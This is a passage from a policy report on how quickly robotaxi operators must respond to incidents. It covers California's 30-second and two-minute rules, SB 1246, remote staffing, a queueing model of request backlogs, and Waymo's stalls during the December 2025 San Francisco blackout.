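| Original | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Stricter threshold | 8.0 | 2.0 | 100 | 7% |
| Original with second check | 9.4 | 0.6 | 50 | 16% |

The second check outperforms the stricter threshold on every measure because it uses new evidence, such as a camera image of the point of contact. If it used only the same accelerometer data, it would tend to repeat the first detector's mistakes.

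When devices report crashes directly to the emergency services, false alarms can burden dispatchers, as has happened with Apple's phones and watches. The iPhone 14, released in 2022, calls 911 when it detects what seems to be a severe car crash, unless the user cancels during a countdown. Skiers' falls can also trigger the call. In one weekend, dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automated crash notifications from skiers' devices, none of them for an emergency (MacRumors, 2022). The dispatch centre in nearby Pitkin County was getting 15 to 20 such calls a day (KUNC, 2023), and a county in Minnesota counted 155 false calls in part of one winter, according to Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*.

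Each of these calls takes up staff time. OPB's *Oregon’s 911 system sees 40% jump in accidental calls* (2023) explains that a call taker must ring the number back, and if nobody answers, an officer has to find the caller. Apple adjusted the detector and said the detector had already helped save several lives, but MacRumors (2023) found it unclear whether the adjustment had reduced false calls from skiers.

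A robotaxi with nobody on board has no user to cancel a false alarm, so a remote assistant has to do it. The sensible first response to a doubtful alarm is to keep the car still while the assistant looks through its cameras, and to alert the emergency services only if the assistant confirms an incident or cannot rule one out. A false alarm then causes a short stop, which is tolerable at a kerb but dangerous on a motorway. Penalising only missed incidents would encourage operators to pass every alarm on to the emergency services.

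### What the recorder has to keep

California requires each deployed car to have a recorder that saves the automated driving system's sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The data must be stored in a read-only format and be retrievable with a commercially available tool, and the manufacturer must keep it for three years. The state's testing rules contain a similar requirement.

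The minimum recording covers the thirty seconds before impact, which is enough to reconstruct how most crashes happened. A recorder that met only this minimum would have captured the Cruise collision but none of the dragging that followed. The duty also applies only to collisions, so the rule does not require a car that blocks a fire station to save any data. The department asks companies how many minutes an immobilized test car stood before a human drove it away, but they need other records to answer.

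To measure response time, an investigator needs data from the machine and the operator's control room, recorded until the scene is clear.

| Moment | What to record | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Sensor data and position from before the event | Machine |
| Detection | The first internal alarm and any request for help | Machine |
| Human engaged | When a person took the case, and what was on the screen | Control room |
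| Danger stabilised | When staff sent each instruction, and when the machine carried it out | Both |
| Scene cleared | Movement and position until the way is free | Machine or recovery crew |

The clocks in the car and the control room must also agree. If the car's clock runs 20 seconds ahead, an operator that took 40 seconds to answer can appear to have met a 30-second limit.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) reports that an aircraft's flight data recorder covers 17 to 25 hours, while a car's event data recorder covers as little as 30 seconds. Flight recorders date from 1958, and modern ones store more than 1,000 kinds of measurement. The main engineering standard for car recorders, IEEE 1616, first appeared in 2004.

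In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots, which they named the "ethical black box" because they considered it irresponsible to deploy a social robot without one. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) took up the idea but left open what the box should record, how often and for how long, and how to protect people's privacy. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) then set out a draft standard. Under this draft, data flows only from the robot to the box, so the box cannot affect the robot's behaviour, and new records overwrite the oldest when the memory is full.

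The draft is better suited to timing responses than California's minimum. The box records continuously, without needing a collision to trigger it. Each entry gives the time on both the box's clock and the robot's, in case they differ. The draft includes fields for touch sensors, gyroscopes, accelerometers, camera frames and wireless signal strength, and one for each decision the robot makes and the reason for it. However, all of these fields are optional. The draft also sets no minimum recording time, since capacity depends on the memory fitted, and a robot that keeps running after an accident could overwrite the evidence. A binding version would need a list of compulsory fields, an automatic lock on the data after an incident, and limits on who can see the recordings, which in a home may include family conversations.

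### How a regulator could test detection

The response-plan tests that companies describe in their California safety cases may be simulations, dry runs or tabletop exercises. Each company designs and judges its own tests. A regulator could instead stage incidents without telling the control room when they will happen. On a closed track, inspectors could slide a dummy partly under a parked robotaxi, set out a false construction zone or cut one of the car's network connections. They could press a padded force sensor against a humanoid robot's arm, or trip the robot over a mat. The inspectors would know when each incident began, so they could measure the detection time exactly.

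The test should also include harmless events, such as slammed doors and plastic bags, because otherwise a detector that sounds constantly would get a perfect score. A short test can expose a bad detector, but showing that a detector is very good takes many trials. A detector that catches exactly 99% of injuries has about a 5% chance of catching all of 299 staged injuries (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05), so it takes 299 trials without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a detector catches at least 99%. Twenty trials without a miss are compatible with a detector that misses one injury in eight.

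Staged incidents may also be easier to recognise than real ones. Navasardyan and colleagues criticise earlier robot benchmarks because a detector could score well by picking up traces of how the researchers had produced the failures. Inspectors would have to vary how they stage incidents, and repeat the tests after major software updates and in new operating areas.

To check how well an operator detects dangers that the inspectors have not thought of, a regulator could compare the operator's incident log with emergency calls, police notices and insurance claims. Suppose that outsiders reported 50 incidents in a year and the operator had already detected 40 of them itself, a detection rate of 80%. If the operator detected 80 incidents in total, the true number is about 100, and both the operator and outsiders missed about ten of them. This estimate assumes that the incidents outsiders report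 are no easier for the operator to detect than the rest. In practice, a loud crash is likely to appear in both sets of records and a quiet one in neither, so the real detection rate is probably lower.

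## Rules on answering calls and moving vehicles within minutes

In January 2023, eight months before the Cruise crash, San Francisco officials asked California to limit how long operators could take to respond to incidents. SFCTA's *Final Comments at DMV AV Hearing* (2023) proposed that every state permit include response-time targets for disabled cars, crashes and other emergencies. The legislature granted some of this in 2024 with Assembly Bill 1777 (AB 1777), whose time limits took effect on 1 July 2026. They cover how soon an operator must answer an emergency official and how soon it must tell its cars to keep out of an area, but no limit covers how soon a car must get out of the way.

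### The clocks in force since July 2026

The binding text, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, contains three clocks.

| Limit | Starts when | Stops when | Who can time it | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone line: 30 seconds | An emergency official calls the dedicated number | Remote staff with situational awareness pick up | The caller and the company | Whether the call achieves anything |
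| Voice link at the car: 30 seconds | An official makes a request through the car's two-way voice device | The official reaches remote staff | The official and the company | Everything after first contact |
| Geofencing message: 2 minutes | The company receives the message | The company issues a direction to its fleet | The company; the sender knows only when the message went out | When the cars leave |

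The company must staff the phone line whenever its cars are on public roads. The person who answers must have situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what is happening around the car, so a switchboard that only takes messages does not satisfy the rule. In the hypothetical fire-station case, a call handler answered after 20 seconds. If that handler could not see the street, the company missed California's 30-second limit, because the remote assistant opened the camera feeds 30 seconds after it expired.

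The clause does not specify what the employee must be able to see. It is also hard to apply literally to a telephone call, because the employee cannot have situational awareness of a car before learning which car the caller means. A regulator would have to decide whether the response time ends when the employee answers or when the right camera feed is open. The voice link largely avoids this problem because the request comes from a particular car.

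Both 30-second limits cover only the time to first contact. The company must also have remote staff who can immobilise the car, let an emergency official move it, or move it as the official directs, but the rule sets no time limit for any of these. In June 2023, putting a Waymo car into manual mode took over eight minutes while the car blocked a San Francisco fire engine. The same delay today would not breach either limit if an employee had answered within 30 seconds.

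The time limits apply only to vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). The same package of regulations allowed driverless heavy lorries on California's roads. Remote staff for those lorries must follow first responders' directions when conditions force a detour, but the regulation sets no time limit for doing so.

Manufacturers largely vouch for their own compliance, certifying in their permit applications that they meet the limits. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, bars the DMV from renewing, reinstating or expanding a permit unless the manufacturer certifies full compliance. In its comments on the draft, San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA, 2025) pointed out that companies would not have to submit data showing how often they met the 30-second standard. It added that the draft required backup networks and continuous monitoring for the link between a car and its remote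 staff, but nothing comparable for the links that emergency crews depend on. The final text has no such requirement for those links either.

The DMV can ask a company for records of a particular event. Its draft gave companies 72 hours to answer a preliminary notice, while the final version calls for a good-faith effort to answer within a reasonable time, unless the department sets a deadline. Emergency services are better placed than the DMV to check whether companies answer calls in time, since a dispatch centre that records its calls knows how long each one rang.

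### Two minutes to issue an instruction

An *emergency geofencing message* is an electronic instruction from an emergency official to an operator to keep its fleet out of a defined area. The operator has two minutes to direct its fleet to comply. The cars themselves have no deadline for leaving, though many news reports have said they must leave within two minutes.

The statute sets a deadline for issuing the direction: "Within two minutes of receiving an emergency geofencing message, a manufacturer shall issue direction". That deadline is easy to misread in other sources. The California DMV's press release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) states that companies must "direct their fleets to leave the identified areas within two minutes", which could mean either that companies must issue the direction in that time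 or that the vehicles must leave in that time. The summary of a 2024 draft of AB 1777 in LegiScan's *Bill Text* is similarly ambiguous.

A company can meet its two-minute limit for sending an instruction and still have a robotaxi enter a closed emergency zone. Suppose a fire chief closes everything within half a mile of a burning building, and a robotaxi one mile from the building is driving towards it at 25 mph. In two minutes the car can travel more than 0.8 miles, which brings it within 300 metres of the fire. It must then find a way out through the same streets as the fire engines.

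The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which also answers the public comments, gives legal reasons for the choice of wording and no safety or engineering reasons. Commenters had objected that the draft went beyond AB 1777, and the department agreed to follow the statute, as Waymo and other companies had asked.

The dispute over the draft was mainly about how long a closure lasts. The draft would have kept an area closed until the agency that requested the closure lifted it. Under the statute, the official sets a duration at the start and extends it if necessary. San Francisco also wanted the statutory version, because cancelling each message would take up dispatchers' time. The draft wording that SFMTA quoted already required the company only to "direct its fleet" within two minutes, so it was the legislature that chose to apply the time limit to the company's instruction.

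There is a reasonable case for that decision. A company controls when it sends an instruction, but not gridlock, a hose across the road or a passenger halfway out of the door. A strict deadline for leaving could also lead cars to drive off past crews on foot. After the Cruise crash, it would be rash to penalise every car that stays put. But a regulator can measure departures without punishing each slow one, because the company knows where its cars are and could report when the last of them left the area.

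According to the DMV's press release, any car already inside the zone must leave and no others may enter. Violations may lead to permit restrictions or suspension, depending on the circumstances. Emergency agencies have to set up the system before they need it, because a company has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to give an agency the information it needs to begin sending messages.

### What operators persuaded the DMV to drop

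The April 2025 draft would have required permit applicants to disclose their response times for retrieving stranded cars and the number and location of their retrieval staff, but it set no maximum response time. Waymo objected that these details change constantly and are commercially sensitive. The department removed the requirement and said it would ask about specific events when necessary. The objection about commercial sensitivity has some merit where competitors operate in the same city. The objection about constant change is weaker, because a company can report a varying time as a range.

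The draft would also have required an override that lets police and firefighters stop or move a car themselves. Companies argued that the state had no power to dictate vehicle design, which is a federal matter, and that cars built without a steering wheel or pedals could not comply. Others worried that published instructions for the override would help people misuse it. Under the final rule, if a car has an override, it must work for police and firefighters, and the manufacturer must train them to use it.

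A similar argument led to the removal of a planned requirement that emergency crews be able to tell from a status indicator, visible from outside, whether the car would stay stopped. The final rule requires only a light inside the cabin that shows when the automated system is engaged. SFMTA replied that the law did not require the change and that it made emergency work more dangerous. A cabin light does little to help a firefighter who is approaching through smoke and needs to know whether the car is about to move.

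Each company must also write a *first responder interaction plan*, a manual on how emergency crews should deal with its vehicles. It explains how to reach remote staff, tell whether the automated system is engaged, and use the override, if there is one, to stop or move the car. The DMV first proposed quarterly reviews of the plan, but settled on at least one a year after companies said crews would lose track of which version applied. San Francisco was concerned that each company's plan is different. A fire crew in a city with three operators may have to remember three procedures at the roadside.

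The department also dropped a proposal that companies amend their permits before changing how crews interact with their cars. It reasoned that the wait could delay useful software updates, such as one that lets firefighters disengage the system faster. (Its reply to Waymo in the same document says that it kept the requirement, but the final deployment rule does not contain it.)

Waymo estimated that complying with the draft would cost tens of millions of dollars over two years, and millions a year after that. It attributed most of this to new reports on braking, breakdowns and system failures, many of which the DMV then cut back or simplified. The estimate is therefore poor evidence that the 30-second and two-minute limits are expensive.

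### Sending someone to the scene: SB 1246

Answering a call quickly is not enough to move a driverless car that has lost power. Writing for the city association Cal Cities, Conklin (2026) argued in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that existing law did not require companies to provide help at the scene, which could leave local crews to deal with the car. Senate Bill 1246 (SB 1246), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, adds that requirement. CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) lists the bill as Chapter 1021 of that year's statutes. Most of the bill's requirements begin on 1 July 2028.

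The main provisions below come from *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (The Legal 500, 2026), by lawyers at Holland & Knight.

| Event | What the law provides | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The company receives a geofencing message | It must acknowledge the message, as well as directing its fleet | 2 minutes |
| A crash or incident immobilises a car, obstructs traffic or emergency access, creates a hazard or needs help on site, or an emergency official or 911 centre asks for help | The company must dispatch a local incident technician | "Immediately" |
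| A fleetwide emergency or system failure occurs | The company must tell affected local governments where its cars are and what condition they are in, and send technicians to cars that remote staff cannot recover | "Immediately" for the notice |
| A car blocks first responders during an emergency | City or county lawyers may sue for a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per vehicle | After 30 minutes |

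A *local incident technician* is a person who can work with emergency officials at the scene and drive or tow the car away. The company must dispatch the technician within a time limit that starts when it learns of the incident, but the limit does not cover the journey, however long it takes. Companies must, however, record technicians' response times and report them to the DMV every quarter, and the department must publish summary statistics for each manufacturer. The public will then be able to compare companies' response times, even though the law does not appear to cap them.

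Earlier versions of the bill did set numerical limits. According to the California Legislature's *SB 1246*, an analysis of amendments, the bill first required a technician to arrive within ten minutes. The amendments replaced this with immediate dispatch, with arrival within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time. A percentage target allows for occasional traffic jams, but a company could meet it and still be late every time in one distant district.

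*SB 1246* (Assembly Committee on Transportation, 2026) covers the bill's May 2026 version, which went further by setting time limits for clearing an obstruction. A company would have had five minutes if the car could still be driven, and 30 minutes if the car needed staff or a tow truck. The Legal 500's account of the enacted law mentions neither these limits nor the 20-minute target.

Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) criticized the bill's "rigid, prescriptive rules" as a departure from performance-based regulation. The think tank also objected that the bill would restart a reform process that AB 1777 had begun only two years earlier. The first objection fits the ten-minute rule, which required companies to send a person whether or not that was the best remedy. It fits the clearance limits less well, because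 performance-based regulation usually means setting a result and leaving the method open, and companies could have met those limits with remote driving, better software or more staff on the street. The Legal 500 observes that developers did not actively support the bill, but that amendments seem to have met some of their concerns.

The blocking penalty comes closest to a limit on clearance time. A fire department can time the obstruction from its own dispatch log without asking the company for data. But the 30-minute threshold is long for an emergency. The invented car blocked the fire station for 14 minutes, and the real blockages at San Francisco's stations in 2023 for which the fire department gave a time lasted between about two and eight minutes, so none would have led to a penalty. Of the delays described so far, only the 40-minute delay to an ambulance during the December 2025 blackout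 would be long enough. The maximum penalty per vehicle is also the same whether the car leaves after 31 minutes or three hours, so a company has little extra reason to hurry once the threshold has passed.

### Texas and the federal government

Texas Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires companies that run driverless vehicles commercially to hold a state authorisation. The state began to enforce this in May 2026. Each company must give the state a plan that explains to first responders how to reach a support specialist who is available whenever the vehicle is operating, and how to remove the vehicle from the road or tow it. The statute does not set a time limit in seconds or minutes for the specialist to answer.

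A duty to be available is harder to enforce than a deadline, because a specialist who takes four minutes to answer was arguably available the whole time. But a deadline for answering would not have helped much at the Dallas gas explosion, where the officer had already reached a human who was still asking for identification. A rule could speed up such calls by setting in advance how officials prove their identity, for example with a code that each agency shares with the operators.

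NHTSA issued its call to action in a letter to developers dated 8 July 2026. According to The Legal 500, the agency asked them to prioritise fixing the interference with first responders and said it would continue to use its enforcement powers against those that did not address significant safety concerns.

On 3 August, Representative Mullin introduced his bill as H.R. 10033. Besides the emergency hotline, it would require standardised guides for first responders, which would address San Francisco's complaint about differing plans. It would also give NHTSA two years to write minimum standards for how driverless vehicles support emergency work. The Legal 500 considers the bill unlikely to advance in this Congress, though its contents could become part of a larger transport bill. On 3 September, the Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles. In it, the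 department promises an early-stage notice about performance standards for automated driving systems, but the strategy creates no binding duties.

### The pipeline rule: a clock that stops when the valve is shut

American pipeline operators have a response-time rule based on a physical result. On 9 September 2010, a Pacific Gas and Electric gas transmission pipeline burst in San Bruno, south of San Francisco. The fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 houses. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the company took 95 minutes to stop the flow of gas. Workers had to drive to the valves on either side of the break and close them by hand.

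Congress called for new pipeline valve rules in 2011, and the federal pipeline regulator issued them in 2022. After a rupture, the operator must fully close the valves that isolate the broken section as soon as practicable, and no later than 30 minutes after identifying the rupture. Ordering the valves closed within that time is not enough, whereas a company complies with California's geofencing rule by sending an instruction.

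The rule also requires new pipelines at least six inches in diameter to have valves that can meet the limit, spaced no farther apart than set maximum distances. After a rupture, the operator has 90 days to complete a summary of what happened, including how the valves performed, and a senior executive must sign the final version.

The weakness of the 30-minute limit is that it starts only when the operator identifies the rupture, so an operator that fails to recognise one has no deadline. This had happened less than seven weeks before San Bruno, when an Enbridge oil pipeline broke near Marshall, Michigan. Control-room staff misread the alarms for 17 hours and twice restarted the pumps. To prevent a repeat, the 2022 rule lists warning signs, such as an unexplained loss of pressure or a fire near the pipe, which the operator must investigate under written procedures. It requires identification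 "as soon as practicable" but sets no number of minutes. Under a robotaxi rule with the same starting point, Cruise could have argued that its time limit started more than six hours after the crash.

In 2023, after industry objections, a federal appeals court struck down the rule for gathering lines, the pipes that collect oil and gas from wells, because the regulator had not properly presented the costs and benefits of applying it to them. The valve requirement also exempts most existing pipelines until the operator replaces them. The pipe that burst in San Bruno dated from 1956, so the requirement would not have applied to it.

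Lawmakers could borrow the pipeline rule's end point for robotaxis but start the clock earlier, for example when the car requests help or an official first calls, whichever comes first. They could not copy the rule exactly, because closing a valve on a burst pipe is almost always right, while moving a stopped car can injure someone. A deadline for clearing cars would need exemptions for cars that may have hit someone, as the Cruise crash suggested, and for cars that the officer in charge of the scene wants left in place.

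## Remote staff and what happens when many vehicles need help at once

An operator can answer within 30 seconds only if a staff member is free. On an ordinary day, a small team can support a large fleet because few cars need help at the same moment. A blackout or flood can leave hundreds of cars needing help at once, and the wait for a free staff member is then longer than any other delay.

### How a help request travels

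In February 2026 Senator Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work, and his office published the replies together. The first, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), is from a company that runs driverless lorries. Waymo's reply describes most clearly the path a request for help takes, and each step can add delay.

1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a question. The delay here is the time the software takes to decide that it needs help.
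2. Waymo's system assigns the question to a free assistant who is certified for that type of request. If nobody suitable is free, the car waits.
3. The data travels to the assistant, which typically takes 0.15 seconds to a centre in the United States and 0.25 seconds to one abroad.
4. The assistant studies the scene and answers.
5. The answer travels back, and the car's software accepts it, postpones it or rejects it. After a rejection, the car may still be stuck.

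Waymo says its remote assistants answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car usually resolves the question itself before the answer arrives. After each answer, assistants return to a shared pool and take the next request from any vehicle, rather than watching particular cars. A separate team of senior staff handles collisions, talks to police and arranges towing.

The network adds a fraction of a second of delay, and the assistant's review adds a few seconds more. Only the wait for a free assistant has no fixed limit.

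### What Markey's investigation found

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. The companies were more open about where these staff work and what licences they hold.

| Company | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? | Where staff work | Driving licence | One-way network delay |
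|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | US | 0.10–0.14 s, at worst 0.5 s |
| Motional | No | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | 0.30 s from the car, 0.08 s to it |
| Nuro | No | United States | US | 0.20 s |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | US, held for three years | Not given |
| Waymo | No | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | US or Philippine | 0.15 s in the US, 0.25 s abroad |
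| Zoox | No | United States | US | At worst 0.33 s |

Waymo has a tool that lets senior staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but said in February that it had used the tool only in training.

About 70 Waymo assistants are on duty at any time, half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 vehicles per assistant, although the letter that gives these figures lists the ratio of staff to vehicles as confidential. The actual ratio at any moment differs because some cars are parked and not every assistant can take every request.

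Markey's office treats Waymo's overseas staff as a serious safety risk, partly because their connection is slower. An extra tenth of a second makes little difference to remote assistance, but research cited in the report suggests that remote driving can become dangerous at a delay of 0.3 seconds. Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose staff can take over the driving, and it gave no figure for its delay.

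A stronger criticism is that cars may follow bad advice. Every company said that its software would ignore dangerous guidance, but federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. A car can reject a path that would hit something it detects, but it is less able to reject a wrong answer about what a scene means, because it often requests help when it can't interpret the scene itself. The report suggests that a slow connection or an assistant without a US licence may have contributed, but offers no evidence of either.

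Senator Edward J. Markey asked NHTSA on 31 March 2026 to investigate the industry's remote operations. He also announced a bill that would set standards for staff location, network delay, qualifications and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The listed standards do not cover staffing levels.

### California's requirements for remote staff

California requires companies to tell the DMV who their remote assistants are and to train and certify them for their tasks, according to the California Assembly paper. Assistants must carry out emergency crews' directions and be able to bring a car to a controlled stop. A company that uses remote drivers must also explain which driving tasks they may perform, in what circumstances, and how it ensures someone is available.

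Both kinds of staff need a valid driving licence. The DMV has confirmed that a foreign licence counts, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines is compatible with the rule. Remote drivers, but apparently not the other staff, must also have held a licence for three years and have no penalty points for negligent driving. The company must immediately remove anyone who stops meeting the conditions.

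Remote drivers of heavy lorries may drive at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift. Remote drivers of other vehicles have no such limit, though California's taxi drivers do. Company practice varies widely. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

The paper doesn't list a minimum number of staff for a given fleet size, so a company whose staff are all well qualified could still have far too few of them.

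### Two crashes under remote driving

Remote driving can free a car that does not respond to advice, without the wait for a field worker. In its letter, Tesla calls it a last resort for moving a badly placed vehicle. Staff can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped.

Remote driving has also caused crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two in Austin, Texas, which became public after Tesla stopped redacting parts of its federal reports. In July 2025 a safety monitor in the car asked for help. A remote operator took over, sped up, and drove over the kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026 another remote operator hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. Neither car was carrying passengers.

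The second car was within Tesla's 10 mph limit. A car at 9 mph travels 1.2 metres in 0.3 seconds, so a speed limit makes collisions less severe but does not prevent them. Tesla has not disclosed how often its staff drive remotely, so a crash rate cannot be calculated from these two crashes. They do suggest that a regulator should count remote driving separately from remote assistance and ask for the network delay at the time of each crash.

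### How a small increase in requests can stop a fleet

The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang published the standard formula for waiting times in 1917, for telephone exchanges. Call centres still use a version known as Erlang C to decide how many people they need. It assumes that requests arrive at random, that handling times vary in a particular random way, that any member of staff can take any request, and that nobody gives up waiting. The symbols are:

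- λ, the number of requests per minute
- h, the average number of minutes that staff spend on a request
- A = λ × h, the workload, or the average number of staff busy at once
- N, the number of staff on duty
- C, the probability that a request has to wait at all
- t, a waiting time in minutes.

C = W ÷ (D + W)

W = (A^N ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − A)

D = 1 + A + A² ÷ 2! + … + A^(N−1) ÷ (N−1)!

Probability of waiting longer than t = C × e^(−(N − A) × t ÷ h)

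Here N! means N × (N − 1) × … × 1, and e is about 2.718. The formula works only while A is smaller than N. Otherwise work arrives faster than the staff can do it, and the queue keeps growing.

Suppose each of a fleet's 1,000 vehicles makes one request an hour, and each request takes one minute to handle. The fleet then makes 16.7 requests a minute, so A is 16.7. With 22 staff, C is about 0.155.

Probability of waiting over 30 seconds = 0.155 × e^(−5.33 × 0.5) ≈ 0.01

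Only about 1% of requests wait longer than 30 seconds, and 85% do not wait at all. A regulator who checked this company on a normal day would find excellent service.

Now suppose that the traffic lights fail, each moving vehicle makes five requests an hour, and a vehicle stays where it is until it gets an answer. The workload rises to 83, far above 22. If every vehicle went on making requests at that rate, more than 600 requests would be open after ten minutes. But a stopped vehicle is already waiting and makes no new requests, so the growth slows as more of the fleet comes to a halt:

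Change in stopped vehicles per minute = (1,000 − stopped vehicles) × 5 ÷ 60 − 22

The first part is the number of new requests from vehicles still moving, and the 22 is the number of requests the staff finish each minute. With the usual 17 vehicles receiving help at the start, about 420 are stopped after ten minutes. About 400 of them are in the queue, so a new request waits about 18 minutes.

The number of stopped vehicles would eventually settle at 736. The other 264 would make 22 requests a minute, as many as the staff can answer. The queue would then look stable to staff in the control room, even though nearly three-quarters of the fleet was stopped.

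Adding staff helps less than one might expect, as the results of three responses begun at the ten-minute mark show.

| Response after ten minutes | Result |
|---|---|
| Double the staff to 44 | The number of stopped vehicles still rises, to about 470, and new requests wait about ten minutes |
| Raise the staff to 90 | The queue disappears about 13 minutes later |
| Tell all vehicles, including those waiting, to proceed without asking | The queue disappears almost at once, if the vehicles can proceed safely |

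The queue in a real fleet can be shorter or longer than the model predicts. Many cars resolve their own questions, which shortens the queue, but a stopped car blocks others, which may then ask for help too. Nobody outside the companies can confidently apply the formula to a real fleet, because it requires the rate of requests, which all seven companies refused to give Markey.

### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

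A real fleet faced a similar test during the blackout. A fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to cross.

Four of the eight times below come from Waymo (2026), the company's 30 January filing to the CPUC. The time of the first complaint comes from Lightsource. The texts and the statement to the press appear in *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a *San Francisco Chronicle* story reprinted by Mass Transit.

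| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals, which cause its cars no notable trouble |
| 2:30 p.m. | A caller to the city's 311 line makes the first complaint about a stalled Waymo car |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts to recall some cars because of power cuts at its own facilities |
| 4:00 p.m. | Waymo tells the *Chronicle* that it is still serving the city |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
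| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars |
| 8:24 p.m. | The co-chief executive texts that all the reported locations are clear |

The delays affected the emergency services because cars blocked their way and the company's staff did not pick up the phone. The city's emergency director told a hearing in March that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one spent 53 minutes on hold (The Voice of San Francisco). California has allowed only 30 seconds since July. Besides the 40-minute delay to an ambulance, SFCTA reports that Waymo cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

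#### Stops and vehicles

SFCTA reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) also counted more than 1,500 cars, but both appear to have counted stops as vehicles. Waymo's filing gives 1,593 *stoppage events*, which the CPUC defines as stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Only 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so no more than 829 can have stalled there. Stops averaged 1.9 per vehicle, so some cars must have stopped more than once.

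The total is also an imperfect measure of the harm. Waymo says the total includes stops for ordinary congestion, and that assistants may have helped some cars that could have continued without help. The total also leaves out stops shorter than two minutes and counts a two-minute stop the same as an hour-long one.

More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. That leaves at most 63 that needed manual retrieval, which agrees with SFCTA's count of at least 63. A Waymo spokesman told KQED that the company's roadside crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders retrieved two. Waymo notes that some of the retrieved cars were parked out of traffic. For future reporting, California's definition of a vehicle immobilization covers only cars that a human must retrieve or drive, so nearly all the stops of 20 December would fall outside it, however long they lasted.

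#### Waymo's explanation and its fixes

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published three days after the blackout, attributed the stoppages to the requests for confirmation. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came close together and created a backlog.

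This explanation fits the queueing model well, though it may be incomplete. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written before the company gave its explanation, Smith suggested that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. When that happens, answering requests in order of arrival wastes time, because the first car in the queue may be unable to move until someone frees another car.

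Waymo also waited 55 minutes after the surge in requests before suspending the service. Its staff told the March hearing that they had not cancelled trips at once because they wanted riders to reach their destinations, and that PG&E had been too optimistic about when power would return. Both reasons are understandable, but in the model the queue nearly reaches its maximum in less than 55 minutes.

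Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. The company can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there no longer need to consult remote assistance at dark signals, as a Waymo director explained in Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Other changes include more training for hotline staff and a system for ranking problems by urgency.

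Removing the check reduces the number of requests in the queue, which, judging by the model, is more effective than hiring. It also removes a human safeguard at junctions where the software was sometimes unsure. The 7,000 crossings are reassuring, but Waymo does not say how many a human had confirmed. The fix also applies only to dark traffic lights. An earthquake could produce a surge of questions about rubble, crowds or closed roads, and the company would again depend on its staff to answer them.

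At a CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled or to give a timeline, citing trade secrets (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). Three weeks later, after a judge had directed the parties to answer, it disclosed a timeline and the number of stops, but not how many cars had stalled. It also didn't say how long the stoppages lasted, though the commission had asked, and it reserved the right to keep similar data confidential in future. At the March hearing, Waymo again declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. It also withheld the ratio of remote staff to vehicles, the number of extra staff it had hired for surges, and the date by which it would have more capacity.

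### What a staffing rule should require

A fixed ratio of staff to vehicles would not have prevented the jams, though it would be easy to check. In the model, the same 22 people are more than enough when each vehicle makes one request per hour, but they are overwhelmed when each makes five. A rule could instead limit how long requests may wait in a defined stress case, such as when every car in a city sends requests at five times the normal rate.

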